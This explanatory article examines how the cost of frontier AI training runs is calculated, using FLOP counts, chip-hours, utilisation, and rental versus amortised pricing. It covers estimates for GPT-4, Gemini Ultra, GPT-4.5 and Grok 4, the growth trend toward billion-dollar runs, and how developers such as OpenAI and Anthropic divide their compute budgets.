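# The rising cost of frontier AI training runs, and whether custom chips can hold it down

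## What does it mean for a training run to cost a billion dollars?

In a training run, computers use data to adjust the parameters of an AI model. The model is a very large mathematical function, and the parameters are the numbers inside it, which start out random. The biggest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. The computers calculate the model's prediction of what comes next in a stretch of text, compare it with the actual text, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this over trillions of words.

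A developer such as OpenAI or Google carries out many training runs while developing a model, most of them experiments. The final run produces the released model, and people who quote a price for "training" a model usually mean this run. By published estimates, the largest final runs have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the industry now expects to pay a billion or more for a single one.

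### The arithmetic and the chips

The size of a training run is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations in it. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second. A common rule of thumb is that the total number of operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut their text. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) applies this rule to OpenAI's GPT-3. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to make each prediction (one multiplication, one addition) and about four more to work out the corrections. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 167 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁷ FLOP.

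That run is large but realistic. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of models, chips and data centres. It lists the training run for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers seldom disclose the size of their runs, so larger ones may well exist.

Training a model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor would be far too slow, but thousands of these multiplications can happen at the same time, and an accelerator is a chip specialised for that kind of parallel arithmetic. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, named for their original use), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. One such chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven, according to Epoch AI's *What you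 need to know about AI chips*.

Nvidia and AMD design merchant chips, which they sell to any buyer. Google and Amazon design custom chips, which are accelerators made for a company's own AI work, even if the company later rents or sells some of them to others. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all chips of both kinds. Custom chips make it harder to estimate the cost of a training run because they often have no sale price. Nvidia's H100 was priced at $34,000 at its release in 2022, including Nvidia's profit. For a TPU that Google installs in its own data center, there is only Google's cost, which outsiders have to guess. Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of a TPU v4 at about $2,200 based on manufacturing cost and about $12,100 based on the price of a GPU of equal performance, then took the geometric mean, roughly $5,200. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments,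 instead uses an estimate of what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom.

### From operations to dollars

Given the size of a run, its cost follows from a short formula. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, write it as one line. It is easier to follow as two:

chip-hours = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × cost per chip-hour

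A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, or 3,600 seconds. Utilisation, or model FLOP utilisation (MFU), is the share of a chip's advertised peak speed that it achieves on useful training arithmetic. It falls well short of 100% because arithmetic units sit idle while data moves from memory or other chips, and because hardware fails and engineers have to restart training.

A hypothetical training run uses 10²⁷ FLOP on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, close to that of an H100. At 35% utilisation, each chip performs 3.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 1.26 × 10¹⁸ an hour, so the run takes about 790 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $1.6 billion.

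Two of the estimate's inputs are uncertain. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for the main phase of training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Across those ranges, the hypothetical run costs between $1.2 billion and $5.6 billion. Their utilisation range is on the low side because it describes Chinese developers using the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and slower links between chips. They assume even lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model generates answers and the training process rewards the good ones, because generating text makes poor use of the chip's arithmetic units.

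A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. Halving the bits in each number roughly doubles throughput, so an H100's peak is about twice as high for 8-bit arithmetic as for 16-bit. A utilisation figure is therefore useless unless one knows which peak it refers to. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. If the run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, each chip averaged about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. That is 57% of the 16-bit peak, which would be remarkably high, but under 30% of the 8-bit peak, which would be ordinary. Both the chip-hours and the FLOP figure rest on vague public statements by xAI, so this calculation can't establish how efficiently the company trained the model.

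The number of chip-hours in a run doesn't determine how many chips a developer uses. The hypothetical run would take about 90,000 years on a single chip, or 100 days on 330,000 chips. Developers can use fewer chips and train for longer, but only up to a point, because hardware and training methods keep improving and a very slow run would lose to one that began later with better versions of both. Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months, which would still require some 120,000 chips. Real runs have tended to be shorter. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days, according to *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's later GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days.

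The formula can also be used backwards to work out what $1 billion buys. At $2 per chip-hour, it buys 500 million chip-hours, or about 208,000 chips for 100 days. On the same chips at 35% utilisation, that is enough for 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the price fell to $1 per chip-hour, $1 billion would buy twice as much computation, but a developer that used all of it would save nothing. Cheaper computation therefore does not necessarily make training runs cheaper. The cost of a run is also only part of a developer's computing budget, which includes experiments and serving users.

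Data centres contain different chips, so comparing the billion-dollar run with a real site requires a common unit. Computing capacity can be expressed in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. Epoch AI calculates this from the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The comparison uses specification sheets and ignores utilisation, so real performance can differ. By this measure, the largest data centre on Epoch AI's list, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. It could complete the billion-dollar run in about 30 days if it did nothing else.

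The $2 rental price has to cover the chip, the server around it, the network, the building, electricity, staff, the cost of capital and some profit for the cloud company. A developer that owns its hardware pays for all of these except the cloud company's profit. The sum is the total cost of ownership (TCO), which accountants state per year or per chip-hour. The hourly figure depends heavily on how long the chip is expected to stay in use. If a chip with its share of server and network costs $40,000 and runs continuously for four years, that is $1.14 per chip-hour before building, power and finance. Over six years, it is $0.76. Idle time raises the cost of each hour the chip is used.

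### Four sums that go by the name of cost

In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that many models then cost $100 million to train and that some in training were closer to $1 billion, as ITPro reported. Such figures could refer to any of four sums, which can differ more than tenfold for the same model.

The biggest cost figure is usually the purchase price of the whole cluster, meaning all the chips, servers and networking needed for training. Cottier and colleagues estimate it at $800 million for GPT-4, which by this measure was nearly a billion-dollar model in 2022. The purchase price is the right number for judging who can afford to enter the business, but it overstates the cost of one model because the hardware remains in use after the run ends.

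Amortised cost counts only the share of the purchase price that the run uses up, plus energy. Cottier and colleagues tie the loss of value to progress in price-performance, the computing speed a buyer gets per dollar of hardware. On their assumptions a chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year. For the run itself they use an approximation:

amortised hardware cost ≈ value at start of run × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

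Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate of depreciation. With energy included, the GPT-4 run comes to $40 million, a twentieth of the cluster's price.

Rental cost is the chip-hours multiplied by a market price, as in the worked example. It can be calculated without knowing when the developer bought its hardware or how fast that hardware depreciates. For OpenAI, which owned little hardware in 2024 and rented from cloud companies, it comes close to the actual bill. For a company that owns its chips, it tends to be too high. Cottier and colleagues found rental estimates about twice their amortised ones on average, but the gap varies. Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's cost both ways, once at about $2 per H100-hour and once from depreciation plus 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and got $490 million each time. Renting at that price seems to have carried little premium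 over depreciation and electricity.

Full development cost includes the final run, the experiments, failed attempts, fine-tuning and evaluation around it, and the pay of research staff, but not the purchase of training data. Cottier and colleagues assume that total development computing is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2, and they estimate that staff made up 29% to 49% of the total cost for the four models they examined. More recent company accounts suggest that the computing multiple can be much higher.

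A hypothetical model shows how much these measures of cost differ. Its developer trains it for 100 days on the 208,000 chips mentioned earlier. Each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and is a year old when training starts. Electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, and each chip uses as much per hour as in the Grok 4 estimate. Including experiments, development takes 2.2 times as much computing as the final run alone, and staff account for a third of development cost.

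| Meaning of "cost" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of the cluster | 208,000 chips × $40,000 | $8.3 billion |
| Amortised cost of the final run | $29,000 per chip × 57,000 chip-years × 0.32, plus $63 million for electricity | $0.6 billion |
| Rental cost of the final run | 500 million chip-hours × $2 | $1.0 billion |
| Full development cost | amortised cost × 2.2, plus staff | $2.0 billion |

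The highest figure is fourteen times the lowest, for one model on one set of machines. The definitions also allow a choice of prices. Using rental prices instead of amortised ones for the experiments and the final run raises the development cost to nearly $3 billion. Errors in the inputs add further uncertainty. Cottier and colleagues think their estimate of the amortised cost of a GPU-trained model could be off by a factor of three or four in either direction. For TPU-trained models, they allow for a factor of five because the chip's cost is itself a guess.

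Mixing purchase prices with amortised costs is most misleading when measuring a trend. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 at an amortised cost of $40 million. In June 2025 Colossus, where xAI trained Grok 4, contained over $7 billion of hardware by Epoch AI's estimate. The rise between the two was about twelvefold in amortised cost and about ninefold in purchase price, though even the ninefold figure counts all the hardware at Colossus, whether or not xAI used it for Grok 4. Comparing GPT-4's amortised cost with the purchase price of the hardware at Colossus makes the cost of frontier training appear to have risen 175-fold in under three years.

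## How fast has the cost of the largest runs grown?

A growth rate for training costs means little unless every run is priced the same way. Cottier and colleagues used one method to estimate training costs for models published between October 2015 and December 2023, and their result is still the starting point for discussions of the trend.

### Pricing eight years of training runs

The study started with Epoch AI's database of 796 notable models, of which 276 fell within the study period and had an estimate of training computation. It kept every model that was among the ten largest by computation when it was released, which left 45 in the first version. Some of these runs were cheap by today's standards. The most expensive run of 2017, for AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that plays the board game Go, cost about $600,000.

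Cottier and colleagues collected 142 historical hardware prices, 52 for purchase and 90 for rental. For a model trained on GPUs, they usually took the chip's earliest purchase price and multiplied it by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, then by 1.23 to cover the network between servers. Together, these factors make a cluster cost about twice as much as its chips. They then applied depreciation to get the amortised cost of each run.

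The depreciation rate is a weak point in these estimates because it is based on the trend in GPU price-performance. A slower rate lowered estimated costs by 15% on average, and a faster rate raised them by 10%, but the growth rate of costs barely changed in either case. An error that shifts every estimate by the same proportion doesn't affect growth, so the trend is much more certain than the cost of any one model.

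Errors that affect only some of the models are more troublesome, and the main example is the price of TPUs. Only 23 of the 45 models are in the GPU-only growth rate. Nearly all the others, or all of them, ran on TPUs, which Google has never sold, so their prices had to be estimated. Cottier and colleagues put the price at a little over $5,000 for every generation from the first TPU to the v4, although the chip's speed rose from 5% to 28% of an H100's. Without the TPU-trained models, costs grow 2.9-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold. Google's own chips may have held its costs down, or the estimated prices may be too low for the more recent models, and nobody outside Google can tell which.

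The paper's main estimate, which includes TPUs, is that the cost has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, doubling about every nine months. The latest version of the paper gives a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The first version gave a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1, as does the summary on Epoch AI's website, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024). The two ranges are compatible, because a 95% interval is wider than a 90% interval on the same data.

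As a check, Cottier and colleagues also priced 40 of the models at cloud rental rates. They used the rate for a three-year commitment because cloud companies had quoted them prices well below list. In the first version, rental costs grew 2.6-fold a year, close to the main result.

Very few developers have published enough to compare such estimates with actual costs. Meta's training logbook for OPT-175B, a replica of GPT-3, implies that the final run cost $1.98 million. Cottier and colleagues' estimates were $1.5 million at rental prices and $0.7 million amortised. For BLOOM, an open model of about the same size, they attributed roughly $1.2 million of a public grant to the final run, which lies between their amortised estimate of under $1 million and their rental estimate of about $2 million. The amortised estimate was too low in both cases, but the errors are within the study's stated margin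 of a factor of three or four. Both models are small by current standards.

### GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

The two most expensive models in the study were GPT-4, at an amortised $40 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra, at $30 million. Gemini Ultra cost less even though it took more computation. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra. Cottier and colleagues give two reasons for the lower cost. Google doesn't pay Nvidia's markup on its own chips, and the TPU v4, by the study's estimate, had already lost more than half its value when training began.

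Gemini Ultra was a quarter cheaper than GPT-4 by the previous measure, but almost two and a half times as expensive at rental prices. The Stanford AI Index, an annual report that published the first rental estimates with Epoch AI, puts GPT-4 at $78 million and Gemini Ultra at $191 million (reproduced in Smart AI Trends, 2026).

Dividing each cost by the amount of computation shows where the disagreement comes from:

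| Cost per 10²⁴ FLOP | GPT-4 (Nvidia GPUs) | Gemini Ultra (Google TPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| Rental | $3.9 million | $3.8 million |
| Amortised | $2.0 million | $0.6 million |

A customer renting TPUs from Google would have paid about as much per operation as one renting GPUs. But the study's estimates suggest that Google itself paid less than a third as much per operation as the owner of GPT-4's cluster. This is the study's clearest sign that a custom chip can make a run cheaper for the company that designed it, but it depends entirely on a guess at the chip's price. The study allows for a factor-of-five error in its estimates for TPU-trained models, and an underestimate that large would eliminate Google's advantage.

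Cottier and colleagues expected the largest runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. This projection follows from GPT-4's amortised cost of $40 million. If that cost grows 2.4-fold a year from the model's release in March 2023, it reaches $1 billion in 3.7 years, in November 2026. The ends of the 90% interval for the growth rate move the date to March 2026 or November 2027. Starting from the rental cost of $78 million instead moves it to about February 2026.

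### Computation has grown faster than cost

Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that the computation used in the largest language-model runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months, and the total rise is about 10,000-fold. An undated Epoch AI summary gives the same rate, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold.

Epoch AI usually has to estimate the computation used to train each model, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes how. Where the model's size and training data are public, Epoch AI counts the operations directly. Otherwise it multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the utilisation. If neither method is possible, it compares the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose computation it already has. It then selects the models that were among the largest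 at their release and fits a straight line to the logarithms of their computation.

The estimated growth rate depends somewhat on which models and years are included. Epoch AI's analysis of data up to May 2024 found that training compute for models in the top ten had grown 5.3-fold a year since 2010, but that growth slowed to 4.2-fold a year around 2018. That calculation excludes AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master, which used enormous amounts of computation for their time, mostly to simulate games. Including them lowers the rate since 2018 to 3.3-fold. Training compute for language models grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2024, but they started small and were catching up with the largest AI models of other kinds until around mid-2020, which raised their average rate. After that, compute for the largest language models grew about fivefold a year, with a wide interval of 3.1 to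 7.3.

Epoch AI also tested the rate by projecting forward from GPT-3, which came out in May 2020 and took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. At four- to fivefold growth a year, the largest run would take 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, when Gemini Ultra came out. The estimate for each model falls within the range for its month.

If computation grows fivefold a year and cost only 2.4-fold, each operation must be getting much cheaper. Better chips account for part of this. Cottier and colleagues assumed that price-performance improves by about 38% a year. That rate is for 32-bit arithmetic and excludes the one-time gains from moving to shorter number formats. The growth rates for computation and cost also cover different years. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in computation since 2010 to higher spending and a smaller part to better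 hardware.

The dashboard's estimate of cost growth is also higher, at 3.5-fold a year. It has no interval but is consistent with the dashboard's other figures. Since 2023, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 49% a year, and fivefold growth in computation divided by 1.49 is 3.4-fold growth in cost. Over three years, costs would rise 14-fold at 2.4-fold a year and 43-fold at 3.5-fold a year.

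### Later models against the trend

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, after the period that Cottier and colleagues studied, so it can serve as a test of their findings. Epoch AI estimated that training it took 246 million H100-hours, based on what was known about the training of its predecessor, Grok 3, and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled it up. Grok 4's rental and amortised costs both come to $490 million, so that figure can be compared with either of the estimates for GPT-4.

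Between the releases of GPT-4 and Grok 4, 28 months apart, the amortised cost of the record run rose twelvefold, or 2.9-fold a year. The rental cost rose sixfold, or 2.2-fold a year. If amortised costs had grown from GPT-4's $40 million at 2.4-fold a year, a record run in July 2025 would have cost about $310 million. At 3.5-fold, it would have cost $740 million. Grok 4's cost lies between the two, and its growth rate is near the upper end of the interval that Cottier and colleagues found. Since each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three or more, one model isn't enough to decide between the rates, but it does show that their trend held up reasonably well for about a year and a half beyond their data.

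Training Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 25 times as much computation as GPT-4. It cost about $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, half of GPT-4's amortised figure and a quarter of its rental figure. The largest run still became more expensive, because the amount of computation grew faster than its unit price fell. Gemini Ultra, from a year and a half before Grok 4, cost less per unit, at an estimated $0.6 million per 10²⁴ FLOP.

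For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI had better evidence on the hardware than on the computation. It used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, to help estimate the size of the cluster, and gave a low and a high value for each input:

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |
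| Resulting cost | $130 million | $1.2 billion |

Both costs in the last row are unlikely. The inputs are 10th and 90th percentiles, so Epoch AI thinks each has a one-in-ten chance of being below its low value. If the three are independent, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all of them are below their low values. A small cluster might well have been paired with a long run or a high price, which would partly offset its effect on the cost. If each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the middle estimate is about $390 million, with an 80% chance that the cost was between $200 million and $750 million and around a 3% chance that it exceeded $1 billion.

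OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024. That year, Dario Amodei said that models then in training cost closer to $1 billion. GPT-4.5's final training run alone probably cost well under that. If experiments raise the cost by a factor of 2.2, as Cottier and colleagues assume, the total comes to roughly $860 million, so Amodei may have meant the full computing cost of developing a model like this one. He may also have meant a different model.

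In the same week as GPT-4.5, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its leading model. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, wrote that Anthropic had told him the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company did not say which costs it had counted. At face value, that is around a tenth of the cost of GPT-4.5. With H100s at $2 an hour and 35% utilisation, $30 million to $50 million would buy 2 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's run two years earlier. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-4o in a similar range, at 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost $16 million to $80 million on the same assumptions.

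The record cost of a training run has therefore risen much faster than the cost of training some leading models. As computation gets cheaper, a developer can keep improving its models for several years at roughly the same training cost, and two of the leading companies apparently did so for a time with their most widely sold models. Anthropic added in its message to Mollick that its future models would be much bigger.

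The table lists the estimates for the largest or best-documented runs. The GPT-3 figure is the amortised hardware cost of the model's whole development, which Cottier and colleagues estimate at $4 million, divided by 2.2. The AI Index's estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B appears to use rental prices, like its earlier ones.

| Model | Release | Computation (FLOP) | Amortised cost | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
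| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | about $2 million | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | $78 million |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | $30 million | $191 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | – | – | $170 million |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | – | – | $200–750 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $490 million | $490 million |

### Has any run passed a billion dollars?

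Evidence is thinner for the models of 2026 because developers publish less. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they make public, also fell from 58 to 40, according to a Fudan University commentary on the AI Index.

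Without the parameter and token counts, nobody can calculate the number of operations, and without the duration, nobody can calculate the chip-hours. Cost estimates then have to rely on benchmark scores, which are a poor guide to spending. This method assumes that developers get similar performance from similar amounts of computation, so it overestimates the spending of a company with better training methods. It could easily have overestimated the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

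Financial disclosure has increased, at least for Anthropic. The company filed a prospectus in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. But we can learn little about the price of one run from a company's total.

In the most systematic public record, the most expensive training run cost well under a billion dollars. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database month by month, using amortised costs in 2023 dollars. By July 2026 the highest cost had risen about tenfold since GPT-4, which would make it around $400 million. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have taken it to about $740 million by then. Costs may have grown more slowly than before, but missing estimates are probably the better explanation, because the database covers only some models and developers disclose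 least about the newest and largest.

Higher figures for 2026 are inferred. Based on each company's power capacity, one commenter on the essay *My picture of the present in AI* judged about 10²⁷ FLOP reasonable for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and for an OpenAI model code-named Spud. In late 2025 each company had perhaps one to two gigawatts of computing capacity for all purposes. If 300 megawatts of that went to one run, it would power about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. With 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, either cluster would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in three months.

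On H100s, this comes to some 430 million chip-hours, which would cost $650 million at $1.50 per hour, about $0.9 billion at $2, and $1.3 billion at $3. The total can therefore fall above or below the threshold depending on the hourly price, and every input is a guess about what the companies could have done. The commenter seems to have had only pretraining in mind, the phase in which a model learns to predict text, so reinforcement learning would add to the cost.

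Quantum Zeitgeist's *MIT Calculates Cost of Training Opus 4.7 Model In 1946* reports a much lower estimate, about $105 million, for training a model like Anthropic's Claude Opus on current hardware. The researchers needed only a round figure to show how far computers have improved since the 1940s, so the estimate is weak evidence of what Anthropic paid. Opus is also a different model from Mythos.

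For the newest models, such as Claude Fable, GPT-6 and Gemini 4, what developers could afford is easier to estimate than what the runs cost. Several developers could afford a billion-dollar run, which at $2 per GPU-hour means about 208,000 H100s for 100 days. Epoch AI's November update lists xAI's Colossus 2 data centre at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the size of New Carlisle. Epoch AI estimates in *Data Insights* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

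The cost trend also suggests that a final run costing more than $1 billion has probably taken place already. If costs continued to rise 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million, the largest run would have reached $1 billion around May 2026. The date would be July 2026 at 2.0-fold growth and February 2026 at 3.5-fold. The conclusion rests on extrapolation and on what developers could afford, since none of these figures is based on a published bill or a developer's own account of its chips and training time.

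## How much of a developer's computing budget goes into one run?

Outsiders can only estimate what most training runs cost, but some developers have shown investors their total spending on computing, and journalists have reported the figures. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on computing in 2024. The final runs of the models it released around that time probably account for less than a tenth of that. The rest paid for experiments, runs that never became products, and answering users' questions.

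### What the computers do the rest of the time

Before a large run, a developer does many small ones. Researchers change one thing at a time, such as the mix of training data or the design of the network, and check whether the model's errors decrease. They also train a series of models of increasing size, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate it to the size they intend to build. An experiment with a thousandth of the computation costs about a thousandth as much, so it is far better to discover a mistake in a small run. Anthropic has a team called Science of Scaling for this work. Its head, Ted Moskovitz, told Air Street Press in *Turning compute into intelligence* that the team works out "how to turn compute into smarter models".

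Seetharaman (2024) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs for a model code-named Orion, and that each fell short of the researchers' hopes. OpenAI paid for the computing whether or not it released the result.

Two other uses, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data, are harder to classify. Synthetic data is text that an existing model generates and developers use to train a new one. In both cases the chips spend much of their time generating text, which engineers call inference, as they do when they serve customers. Research and serving can therefore involve the same model, chips and kind of calculation, and only the purpose determines where the cost belongs in the accounts.

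### OpenAI's $5 billion of research and training

The best-known breakdown of a computing budget is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. Its totals come from The Information and the New York Times, whose journalists had seen documents that OpenAI gave to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research computing "amortized over multiple years". OpenAI had evidently spread its research costs over several years, and Epoch AI assumed two, which puts actual research spending in 2024 at $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes training from research, so Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

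These numbers are approximate. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. If OpenAI had spread its research costs over three years instead of two, the R&D total would be $6 billion. The $1.8 billion for inference presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. But the overall size is plausible, because OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue that year and made a large loss.

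To estimate how much of the $5 billion went into final runs, Epoch AI looked at the models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and March 2025. This window allows for the delay between training a model and releasing it. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI worked from the size of the cluster, as described above. For each of the other models, it estimated a range of computation, which the table converts to dollars at $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilisation.

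| Model | Computation in the final run (FLOP) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | – | $130 million–$1.2 billion |
| GPT-4o | 1–5 × 10²⁵ | $16–79 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 1–10 × 10²⁴ | $2–16 million |
| Sora Turbo (video) | 1–100 × 10²⁴ | $2–159 million |
| o1, o3 and other reasoning models | 1–30% of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | under $1 million–$29 million |
| Others, mainly updates of GPT-4o | 1–100% of GPT-4o | under $1 million–$79 million |

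If each input is set to the geometric mean of its range, the final runs cost about $450 million in total, or 9% of R&D computing spending. GPT-4.5 accounts for $390 million of that. If every input is at its high value, the total is about $1.55 billion, less than a third of R&D computing spending. So although the estimates for individual models are very uncertain, most of the money went to things other than final runs. Denain and Wu found the same pattern at Chinese developers.

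On the middle estimate, OpenAI spent eleven times as much on R&D computing as on final runs. Cottier and colleagues assumed a multiple of 1.2 to 4 for the development of a single model. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because OpenAI's $5 billion also paid for early work on models released after March 2025 and for ideas that failed. Multiplying GPT-4.5's cost by eleven would therefore not give its development cost. The larger multiple is more informative for a company as a whole, because a developer has to pay for unsuccessful runs as well as successful ones to stay at the frontier.

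### Budgets that triple or quadruple every year

Developers' total computing budgets have grown very quickly. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That quarter's annual rate is about 90 times the 2023 level. OpenAI's spending started higher and has grown about threefold a year.

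| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | $0.4 billion |
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2026 | $50 billion (planned) | $18.8 billion (nine months) |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from press reports collected in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI's plan for 2026 comes from court testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites. Anthropic's nine-month figure, which is 4.3 times what the company spent in the same months of 2025, comes from its amended prospectus of November 2, as summarised in Sacra's profile *Anthropic*.

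Spending is only a rough guide to the amount of computation. OpenAI's spending rose 2.4-fold in 2025, while its computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents at the end of each year, rose more than fourfold, partly because newer chips do more work per dollar. In 2026, however, the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% by May (You 2026). Anthropic then needed capacity at short notice and spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter (Rijo 2026), about half of its computing and infrastructure expense for the quarter. Some of the recent growth in Anthropic's budget therefore reflects higher prices.

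Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but according to an internal OpenAI memo it ended the year with about three-quarters as much data centre power. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, that it may pay less for custom chips, that its chips may do less computation per watt, or that the two figures may count different things. The power figure for Anthropic is also a rival's estimate.

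Computing budgets have grown at least as fast as the cost of the largest runs, which has risen 2.4- to 3.5-fold a year depending on the estimate. GPT-4.5 cost $390 million, about 6% of OpenAI's computing budget for 2024. The same share of the company's planned 2026 budget would be about $2.9 billion, and a billion-dollar run would take only 2%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the share spent on its largest run has stayed the same, and it may have fallen as serving models to users has grown.

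### Research against serving

R&D took about three-quarters of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024. By 2025 its share was roughly half, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), or about $8 billion of $16.3 billion. R&D spending therefore grew about 1.6-fold in a year, while inference spending more than quadrupled and accounted for most of the budget's increase.

Epoch AI has also compared Anthropic with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both listed their shares in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. The Anthropic figures are less reliable because they come from press reports of the company's projections in December 2025.

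| Millions of dollars | Anthropic (2025) | MiniMax (January–September 2025) | Z.ai (January–June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| R&D computing | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff and other | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| R&D share of computing | 60% | 79% | 95% |

R&D computing was the largest expense at MiniMax and Z.ai, and apparently at Anthropic too. The companies differed mainly in how much they spent on running models for customers. Z.ai had few paying customers, so nearly all its computation went into developing models. Anthropic had far more revenue and used two-fifths of its computation to serve customers. A low R&D share can therefore reflect commercial success, and it is a poor measure of how much a company invests in its models. At annual rates, Anthropic's R&D computing budget was still about 11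 times Z.ai's and 22 times MiniMax's.

Accounting rules also affect the split. When customers use Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, Anthropic pays for the computation and books all the revenue. Until 2026, Microsoft paid for the chips when it sold access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI booked only a 20% share of the revenue. Epoch AI reckons that this accounting choice could change a developer's estimated computing capacity by 10% to 25%, all of it in capacity used to serve models.

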